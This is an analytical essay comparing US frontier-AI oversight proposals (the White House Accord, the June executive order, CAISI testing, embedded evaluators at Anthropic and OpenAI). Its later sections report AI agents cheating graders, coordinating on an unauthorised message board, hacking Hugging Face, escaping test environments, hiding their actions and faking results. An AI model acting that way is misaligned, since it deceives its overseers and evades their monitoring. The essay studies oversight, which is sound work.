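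The third commitment is weaker than it looks. If a company monitors one in every hundred of its internal test runs and the monitoring works as designed, an auditor could truthfully report that the controls operate as intended, although nobody watches the other 99. The signatories have no common auditor or testing method, and the text sets no deadline and does not require them to publish the results. They did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually define adequate controls.

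The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes the best case for this arrangement. Companies can change their controls as models change, whereas detailed regulations go out of date. They can hire any auditor without waiting for the government to license one. An auditor may find a flaw before it does any harm, and if harm does follow, a court can compare what the company did with what it had promised. Cato also suggests that the FTC could punish a company that breaks its public promise.

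That last point is plausible, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and the signatories wrote that their controls would give customers and the public confidence. The FTC would have a fairly easy case against a company that failed to hire an auditor, but proving that a company's controls weren't "robust" would be much harder. Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

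Cato also has doubts about the Accord. A new developer that hasn't signed it has made no commitments, and smaller companies had no say in standards that may one day apply to them. The text also doesn't define what the government may do to a company that falls short, so Cato worries that officials could impose any penalty they liked, including export controls like those the government used against Anthropic in June. This should trouble companies that prefer voluntary rules because they distrust government, since a statute would at least limit officials too.

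The signatories were open to such a statute, writing, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the Accord only "a start". David Sacks gave it more credit, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same week that AI's progress had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". The voluntary version may therefore have to last for some time.

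### The June order and the unpublished framework

The government's own testing programme began with an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to set up a process with four steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks of hacking ability to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
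2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. News reports often describe them as the period before public release, which may come much later. An earlier draft in May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

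The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. It sets no consequence for a model that does badly, and its benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never count as covered. The voluntary label is also debatable, because within the month the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request, as the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026).

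Officials finished the detailed framework by the order's August deadline and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that they had no plans to publish it. In *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Semafor expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way and pointed out that companies left out of the briefing would have trouble deciding whether to join. Nolan (2026) reported smaller labs' complaints about the secrecy in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. On 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the document in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). It was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing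 AI models remains hidden*.

Classifying the benchmarks makes sense, because publishing them could show a hostile government what American testers consider dangerous and let developers train their models to score just under the threshold. But the order doesn't require secrecy about anything except the benchmarking, including how a company applies, how long a review takes or what officials may do with the results. Opponents of a mandate often argue that it would favour the largest companies, but rules that officials show only to selected companies can do the same.

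### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's agreements have the longest record of any part of the voluntary system. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024 and renegotiated them this year to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. By the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

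Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release and do research with the companies. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. If a model refuses to help design a weapon, testers learn that the refusal works but not what help the model could otherwise provide. Without the safeguards, they can measure what an attacker might get by bypassing them or stealing the model. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

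This is decent evidence that companies will open their models to government testers without a law, but weaker evidence that they would continue if the results threatened an important launch, because a company can leave a voluntary agreement. An administration could also end the programme, because CAISI has no permanent legal standing. Meta and Nvidia, the two companies that argue hardest for voluntary action, weren't among the five developers with agreements in May.

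### The ten-member committee and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the Accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI. He named no members and didn't explain how it would work, so there is little to judge it by, but it sounds more like a national AI safety council than anything else the administration has suggested.

Days later, the White House launched the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* describes it as the government's effort to put the Accord into practice. The Force would assess how adversaries misuse AI and help shape safety standards, while industry would lead on managing risk. The paper predicts that Clayton will let the six signatories set up a self-regulatory organisation, and that the Force will give it voluntary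 guidance and consider whether it needs legal backing. Clayton knows this model from chairing the SEC, which supervises FINRA.

Like a safety council, the Force has a national remit and a role in standards. But it lacks the features that would give a council authority. As described, it doesn't certify models and has no power to stop one, and the president can dismiss its head at any time. Its job also includes protecting America's lead over China, which could conflict with publishing bad news about an American model.

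The Council on Foreign Relations is sympathetic to self-regulation but thinks no one will trust six companies that define safety for themselves. It would add banks, hospitals, government laboratories and public-interest groups as members. These members could object publicly or appeal to a government overseer if the companies rejected their advice. This would be fairly close to Hassabis's original plan.

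### What the signatories have done so far

The public record for the Accord's first ten weeks is thin, and most of it concerns outside scrutiny.

| Signatory | Known outside scrutiny | Relation to the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators from METR; CAISI agreement | Promised METR's access before the Accord, began it afterwards |
| OpenAI | Embedded assessors; CAISI agreement | Promised to host assessors before the Accord, reached agreements in November |
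| Google | CAISI agreement | Signed in May |
| xAI | CAISI agreement | Signed in May |
| Meta | Independent evaluators in several areas, by Zuckerberg's account | Already in use before the Accord |
| Nvidia | None known | |

Even these arrangements don't necessarily fulfil the third commitment. CAISI tests what models can do, whereas the Accord calls for someone to check the company's controls. Embedded evaluators could check those controls if their agreements include this work. Public evidence doesn't establish whether any of the six has carried out the other three commitments in full. Some may have done so privately, and ten weeks is a short time to reorganise a board.

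An older promise gives a better idea of what voluntary commitments can achieve. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, pledged internal and external testing of their systems, partly by independent experts, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with the government's testers about a year later. Google took almost three years to sign one, and Meta still had no agreement at that point.

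## The proposals compared on one model

Anthropic's June 2026 framework, OpenAI's blueprint, Hassabis's framework and the White House Accord all give outsiders some role in checking frontier developers. All four leave much unspecified, the Accord most of all.

| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's blueprint | Hassabis's framework | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers coverage | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP, plus over $500 million a year in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending | Being one of "the most capable" models; thresholds not specified | Benchmark scores above thresholds that the standards body sets | Signing it; meaning of "frontier" not specified |
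| Who tests | The developer and an independent evaluator | CAISI tests models; private auditors and assessors check the company | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The company; an outside auditor or evaluator checks its controls |
| Who pays | Not settled; government money or a pooled fund suggested | Government for CAISI; the developer for its yearly audit; assessors not specified | Mostly industry | Not specified |
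| When testing happens | Evaluator's work is regular and not tied to a release | Before public release, once CAISI is ready | Up to 30 days before release | Controls run during training and deployment; timing of outside checks not specified |
| Internal use | In risk reports, if the model is substantially riskier than public ones | In periodic assessments | Not specified | Controls apply during training and deployment; internal use not named |
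| Published material | Safety framework, system cards, risk reports, evaluator's review | Safety framework, transparency reports, CAISI's findings and the developer's response | Model cards encouraged; test results not specified | Not specified |
| Who decides on release | The developer, unless an agency finds a violation | The developer | The developer at first; later a model must pass the body's tests | Not specified |
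| If testing runs late | No deadline, but giving the evaluator too little time is a violation | The developer may release without penalty | Not specified | Not specified |
| Penalty | Fines, a ban on further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models in use | "Enforceable consequences"; details not specified | Not specified, apart from exclusion from the US market in the compulsory stage | Not specified |
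| State law | Overrides it narrowly, and only if the federal law is at least as strong | Overrides state laws on the same risks | Not specified | Not specified |

Anthropic's October draft bill and November principles would change several entries in its column, mainly on release and internal use.

### A model that can break into a defended network

Suppose a fictional developer, Larkspur, earns $20 billion a year and has trained a model called L5. The computing power used to train L5 far exceeded every threshold, and the model beats every other model on sale in the usual benchmarks. Larkspur's staff use L5 for six weeks before the company gives it to outside testers, and they keep using it during the tests. Larkspur plans to release L5 to the public on day 31, after 30 days of testing. On day 20 of testing, the testers have L5 attack a mock company network with working defences, and it breaks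 in without human help. By then, Larkspur's staff have been using L5 for 62 days.

This is plausible, since Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The finding shows what L5 can do for a tester. How much of that a member of the public could get depends on Larkspur's safeguards, so the finding isn't automatically a reason to cancel the release.

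**Anthropic's framework.** Larkspur and the evaluator know about the break-in on day 20, but the government may not, because a successful attack in a planned test isn't among the incidents that developers must report. The evaluator can publish most of what it learns, but not "matters of national security", and Larkspur could argue that this exception covers the finding. The agency and the public might first read about it in the system card, which Larkspur has to publish when it releases L5.

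Amodei wrote in June that the release of an unsafe model should be "blocked or reversed", and Axios described his plan as an agency that could block a release from the first day. Anthropic's framework, published with his essay, gives the agency less power. The agency could act if the evaluator or Larkspur found a significant risk of catastrophic harm from models "as deployed", even with safeguards. On day 20, L5 isn't on sale yet, so the agency would have to argue that internal use counts as deployment. If that argument failed, it would have to wait for the release before seeking any penalty.

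So Larkspur may release L5 on day 31. But if the evaluator thinks the safeguards are too weak, a release could harm Larkspur badly, and a sensible company would probably wait. Anthropic's October draft gives evaluators 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk, so an evaluator who finished on day 30 could report on day 33, two days after a day 31 release. Under the November principles, regulators could block the release.

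**OpenAI's blueprint.** This example assumes that CAISI's evaluations have become compulsory and that the law gives it 30 days. CAISI runs the test, so federal officials know the result on day 20. They might recommend that Larkspur offer L5's hacking abilities only to vetted security firms. Larkspur can refuse and release L5 to everyone on day 31. It must publish CAISI's findings and its own response, but OpenAI sets no deadline for this, so customers could be using L5 before they can read the warning. Khan compares the arrangement to a "government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) If CAISI isn't ready yet, the evaluation isn't compulsory, so Larkspur could skip it.

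**Hassabis's framework, voluntary stage.** The standards body tells Larkspur what its testers found. Any federal agency or national laboratory that helped with the hacking tests would know too. Only Larkspur can delay the release, and it doesn't have to publish the findings. On day 31 it may release L5, and Hassabis would expect it to work with the body on any critical vulnerabilities that come up afterwards.

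**Hassabis's framework, compulsory stage.** The same people learn of the finding, but now L5 has to pass before Larkspur can deploy it in the United States. If it fails, Larkspur can't sell it there on day 31, but could still sell it abroad and use it internally. The public might see only a delay, because Hassabis doesn't say whether the body would publish its reasons.

Whether L5 fails depends on the pass mark, which Hassabis leaves the body to set. If the body failed every model that can break into a defended network, it might soon keep all the strongest models off the market. It would more likely pass L5 once the safeguards were good enough, and Larkspur's main task between day 20 and day 30 would be to improve them.

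**White House Accord.** The outside auditor checks whether Larkspur's controls work as intended. One control monitors what the models can do. If it had already detected L5's hacking ability, the control worked and the auditor would have nothing to criticise. Another control is meant to stop models from hacking "in unintended ways", but L5 attacked the mock network because the testers told it to. A dangerous ability might therefore not count as a problem under the Accord.

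If the auditor reports it anyway, the Larkspur board committee that receives the report could press for a delay. If the committee is satisfied, Larkspur may release L5 on day 31. Nobody has to tell the government, and companies don't have to publish audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

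Larkspur might also have joined the government's voluntary review under the June executive order, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a separate programme. That review focuses on hacking, so officials would probably know about L5 by day 20. It is unclear what they would do then, because the White House hasn't published the detailed rules.

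### Why the formal veto matters less than it seems

Larkspur may release L5 on day 31 under every plan except the compulsory stage of Hassabis's. Anthropic wants a power to block releases and OpenAI doesn't, but the June versions of their plans lead to the same result for L5 on day 31. The more important difference is that under OpenAI's plan, the government knows about the break-in 11 days before the release.

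That warning could matter a lot, because the administration has already acted without a dedicated law. In June it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after a less alarming finding than L5's. According to TechCentral, Amazon researchers asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and the model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that weaker rival models could do the same. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" against any AI company that becomes inconvenient. An advisory test by CAISI could therefore lead to a block sooner than Anthropic's enforcement process would, but Larkspur would have no published criteria to meet and no obvious way to plan for it.

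The argument over the Accord's verbs matters much less. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies objects that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" have these controls. They use "will" only when promising to meet regularly. But the signatories also wrote that their companies "are committed to doing this", in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Stronger verbs alone wouldn't change what happens on day 31. The Accord has no penalties and no federal agency to supervise it, as The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes.

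The treatment of state law could become expensive for Larkspur after the release, because a large damages award might well cost more than a fine for missing paperwork. If a criminal used L5 to shut down a hospital, Anthropic's framework would still let the hospital bring claims under state law, and following the federal rules wouldn't create any presumption in Larkspur's favour. OpenAI rules out only "blanket safe harbors", which leaves Congress room to write narrower protections.

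### If testing is unfinished on day 30

Now suppose that the testers need until day 51 to find out whether L5's safeguards stop ordinary users from getting the same help.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, Larkspur has to wait until CAISI finishes or its time runs out, whichever comes first. With a 30-day limit, Larkspur may release L5 on day 31 without penalty. With a 60-day limit, it would have to wait until day 51. So although CAISI can't block models, it could delay one by almost three weeks before release, which Anthropic's agency could not easily do. OpenAI doesn't propose a time limit. It also doesn't say whether Larkspur must publish the findings of an unfinished evaluation, so the public might never hear about the break-in on day 20.

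Anthropic's proposal sets no fixed testing period for the evaluator to overrun. If Larkspur released L5 before the evaluator had finished, the evaluator could complain that it had too little time, and the agency could then bar Larkspur from releasing further models until the company fixed the problem.

In the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan, a model that hasn't finished the tests presumably hasn't passed them, so L5 would stay off the US market until day 51. Hassabis sets no time limit, so if the body had too few staff, the wait could be much longer, even for models that turn out to be harmless.

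OpenAI's plan has the opposite weakness, because a staff shortage at CAISI would let developers release models untested. Such a shortage could easily happen. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and expects the main strain to come from hiring scarce experts and setting up classified computing. Developers may notice this difference between the two plans more often than any other, since testers will run late far more often than they will find a catastrophic risk.

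Under the Accord and in the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, Larkspur could release L5 on day 31 even if the testers had not finished.

### If Larkspur never releases the model

If Larkspur decides to keep L5 for its own research, there may be no finding on day 20, because a planned release triggers the testing in OpenAI's and Hassabis's plans.

OpenAI would rely on periodic assessments and wouldn't require anyone to publish the findings. Hassabis's proposal includes no check on a model that stays inside the company, even in the compulsory stage. Being shut out of the market would therefore be only a partial penalty, because a developer whose model failed the tests could still use it to help build the next one.

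Anthropic's framework does better here because it gives the evaluator access to the developer's "most capable models", whether or not they are on sale. The evaluator could therefore still discover that L5 can break into networks. But the public might wait months for a risk report that mentioned L5, as with OpenAI's prototype in July, and the agency's power to restrict internal use would be doubtful unless Congress adopted something like Anthropic's November principles.

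The Accord is the weakest of the four proposals on release, but it has an advantage over Hassabis's plan in this case, because Larkspur should have been monitoring L5 since training began and the auditor should check that it was. However, people outside the company might never learn what Larkspur or the auditor found.

### If a small company adapts an open-weight model

In this version, Larkspur is replaced by Bracken, an invented company with 15 employees and $3 million in revenue. Bracken downloads a very capable open-weight model, trains it further to find security holes in computer networks and plans to offer the new model to the public. Volunteers test the new model and make the same discovery on day 20.

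Anthropic's framework exempts Bracken because it earns and spends too little, however much computing went into the original model. The Accord doesn't apply either, since Bracken hasn't signed it.

Under OpenAI's blueprint, whether Bracken's adapted model would need an evaluation depends on thresholds that don't exist yet. OpenAI wants to avoid unnecessary barriers for developers who build on frontier models, which suggests that Bracken would be exempt. But the adapted model might be one of the most capable at hacking, so a threshold based on capability could include it. OpenAI also wants rules for when "subsequent model versions" need another evaluation, but doesn't say whether a version made by a different company would count.

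Only Hassabis's plan would clearly apply, and only if the adapted model scored above the body's thresholds. Hassabis exempts only models below the frontier and gives start-ups as an example of who makes them, although TechCentral describes start-ups themselves as exempt. Bracken would therefore become a "Frontier Lab" even with 15 employees. In the voluntary stage, it could ignore the body and release its model on day 31. In the compulsory stage, the model would have to pass before Bracken could offer it in the United States.

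Even then, stopping Bracken would do little about the original model, which anyone could still download and adapt in the same way. Incident reporting would also work badly. Khan points out that a duty to report incidents assumes that developers can see how people use their models, which nobody can do once the weights are public. If somebody ran a copy of Bracken's model at home and used it to attack a hospital, Bracken and the original developer might never know.

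## What outside evaluators can see and publish inside the companies

Larkspur's testers found out what L5 could do because the company let them use it to attack a mock network. Other problems are harder to find from outside. Suppose L5 sometimes fakes its results and hides this from the person who assigned the work. Whether an evaluator notices, and whether anyone else hears about it, depends on what Larkspur lets the evaluator see and publish.

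### What each kind of access reveals

An evaluator with access only to the public product can test what customers can do with it. Those tests might reveal a few of L5's faked results, but not how often L5 fakes them inside Larkspur.

A version without safeguards, like those that developers often give CAISI, reveals more of a model's dangerous abilities. Evaluators may still underestimate those abilities if they aren't allowed to fine-tune the model (train it further), as someone who stole the weights could. METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face break-in, was still called ARC Evals when it ran into this problem testing GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an acknowledgement that the testers could not reliably judge GPT-4's risks without the final version and fine-tuning of their own. Since then, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models,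 according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But an early version may behave differently from the one that customers get.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but developers generally don't publish all of it. With the full text, an evaluator could often tell whether L5 made a mistake or meant to deceive someone. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some escaped their test environments, and some tried to hide what they had done. Written reasoning is an incomplete record, though, because a model can be influenced by things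 it doesn't write down.

Training records help explain where a model's habit came from. If Larkspur rewarded L5 whenever an automated checker accepted its answer, L5 may have learned to fool the checker. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR argued that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, so they could trace misbehaviour to its causes. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but Ajeya Cotra of METR points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests.

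Evaluators can learn what a company already knows by reading its internal documents, and METR has read some of Anthropic's while reviewing the company's risk reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) relied partly on evidence from an earlier review: a version of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Evaluators can also report how the public and private evidence differ, which they couldn't learn from testing a model. After reading both versions of Anthropic's August report and other internal data, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported.

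Evaluators can use interviews to learn what nobody wrote down, or what they wouldn't know to ask for. An engineer at Larkspur might mention that a colleague had noticed the faked results months ago and dropped the matter because a launch was close. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

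### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to giving an evaluator all of this. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools about equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Press reports give no end date for the arrangement.

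Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models remain off limits to evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about architectural details leaking because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. Withholding the architecture could matter for safety, because a model's architecture can affect how much of its reasoning it does in readable words, and an evaluator who relies on reading that reasoning would want to know.

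METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information that falls into narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing what was removed. This right is valuable because readers who know that METR objects to a redaction can trust Anthropic's reassurances less.

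Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Those in the middle tier get less access than METR but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

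Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic then became more open in them. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

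Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, arguing that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Krell is probably right that much of the material will go unread. That makes a clean report from METR fairly weak evidence that nothing is wrong at Anthropic, but any serious problem the six people found would still be real.

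### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access too. On 16 November the company named four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, an AI safety research group; Transluce, a research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. OpenAI gives each an agreed task and related material.

| Assessor | Task | Duration | Who publishes |
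|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Apollo, in two reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | METR |
| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Transluce, but not results about internal-only models |
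| Goodfire | Help monitor and debug training runs by analysing model internals | Not stated | Goodfire, though it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Under OpenAI's announcement, the company can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists what its team of six can see: code, datasets, reinforcement learning results with the available reasoning and rewards, and versions of models saved partway through training. This is far more access than a tester of the public product gets, but it covers only particular claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, though it has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable.

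OpenAI can also redact the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo may explain how the redactions affect those conclusions.

The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. If any other employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee told Apollo that somebody had switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo would have to find records of this or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the assessment. A rule like this is reasonable, since employees can be mistaken, but an employee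 with bad news would have to trust OpenAI's process to make it public.

METR has more freedom within its task, since it can set its own priorities for studying the training run and design its own experiments. But OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two have preliminarily agreed on another assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

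Critics say none of this amounts to employee-like access. Von Arx pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but objects that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That objection matters because the White House Accord calls for someone to check a company's controls, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the Accord. OpenAI's claim is partly fair, since Apollo will test whether the company could detect a model working against it.

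OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. That may well be true, and the four projects could produce important results. But the assessors can only pursue questions they agreed on in advance, while an employee can usually follow a suspicion from one project to the next.

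### What the access has produced

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best-known result so far. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research published it on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI didn't pay for the work. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access and free use of their models.

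The investigators found that around 1,200 OpenAI agents had worked together to cheat on hacking tests, some of which were impossible to solve honestly. The agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board, delegated work to one another and looked for ways to trick the system that graded their answers. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) recounts that some described "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm". Hugging Face's logs could show what the agents did to the company, but investigators needed access to OpenAI's records of the agents' reasoning to explain why they did it and how they organised themselves.

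The agents had been hacking various systems for two months before anyone realised, but OpenAI let METR investigate only the week of the attack on Hugging Face and spend only a few days in its offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months, but in less depth.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous", because the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed the model. The team noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught them. These problems don't undermine the main findings, which reflect badly on the agents, but the team could easily have missed something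 worse.

For about 11 weeks, ending on 29 October, METR studied data on training, computing power and unreleased models at Anthropic, and interviewed staff. Its most important finding was an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Its estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

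Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His argument is plausible on safety grounds and also commercially convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence it applies to.

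McCandlish said this project was separate from the embedded team, whose reports may be more open. But Anthropic still considers information about training and computing power commercially sensitive, so the same conflict could easily come up again.

An outside review by METR and Redwood Research also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, which OpenAI was expanding during the review. OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary. Under the review's terms, they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo's terms are better in this respect.

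Cotra thinks access for evaluators isn't enough if the public gets only their verdict. Researchers don't yet have a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, so two competent evaluators could look at the same evidence and disagree. Other researchers can't work out who is right, or develop better standards, unless they see the evidence too. Heavy redaction therefore does more harm in AI than it would in banking, where examiners can work in private because people broadly agree on how to value a loan.

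### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to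 safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' open letter described, and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details, because the company generally keeps employment matters private.

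People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had parted with the three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI and the researchers therefore both seem to accept that contact with evaluators played some part. They disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether that was OpenAI's real reason. OpenAI hasn't published evidence that would settle either point, and the researchers may not know everything the company found.

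The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the case as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI still included METR among the assessors it named six weeks later, but Balesni and his former colleagues regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the case could make its staff more cautious with evaluators. An employee who isn't sure what counts as confidential will probably say less, and a law that protects whistleblowers might not cover someone who answers an evaluator's question. OpenAI's list of approved employees may help those on it, because they know they have permission to talk. Anthropic's rule lets staff treat METR's team as colleagues except on a few listed subjects, which gives many more people that assurance.

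### Trade secrets and model security

The companies' main objection to deeper access is that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and what it learns about a training method at one would be valuable to the other. Companies can't hide everything valuable, because evaluators may need that information to judge how risky a model is. NDTV calls this a key sticking point in the negotiations.

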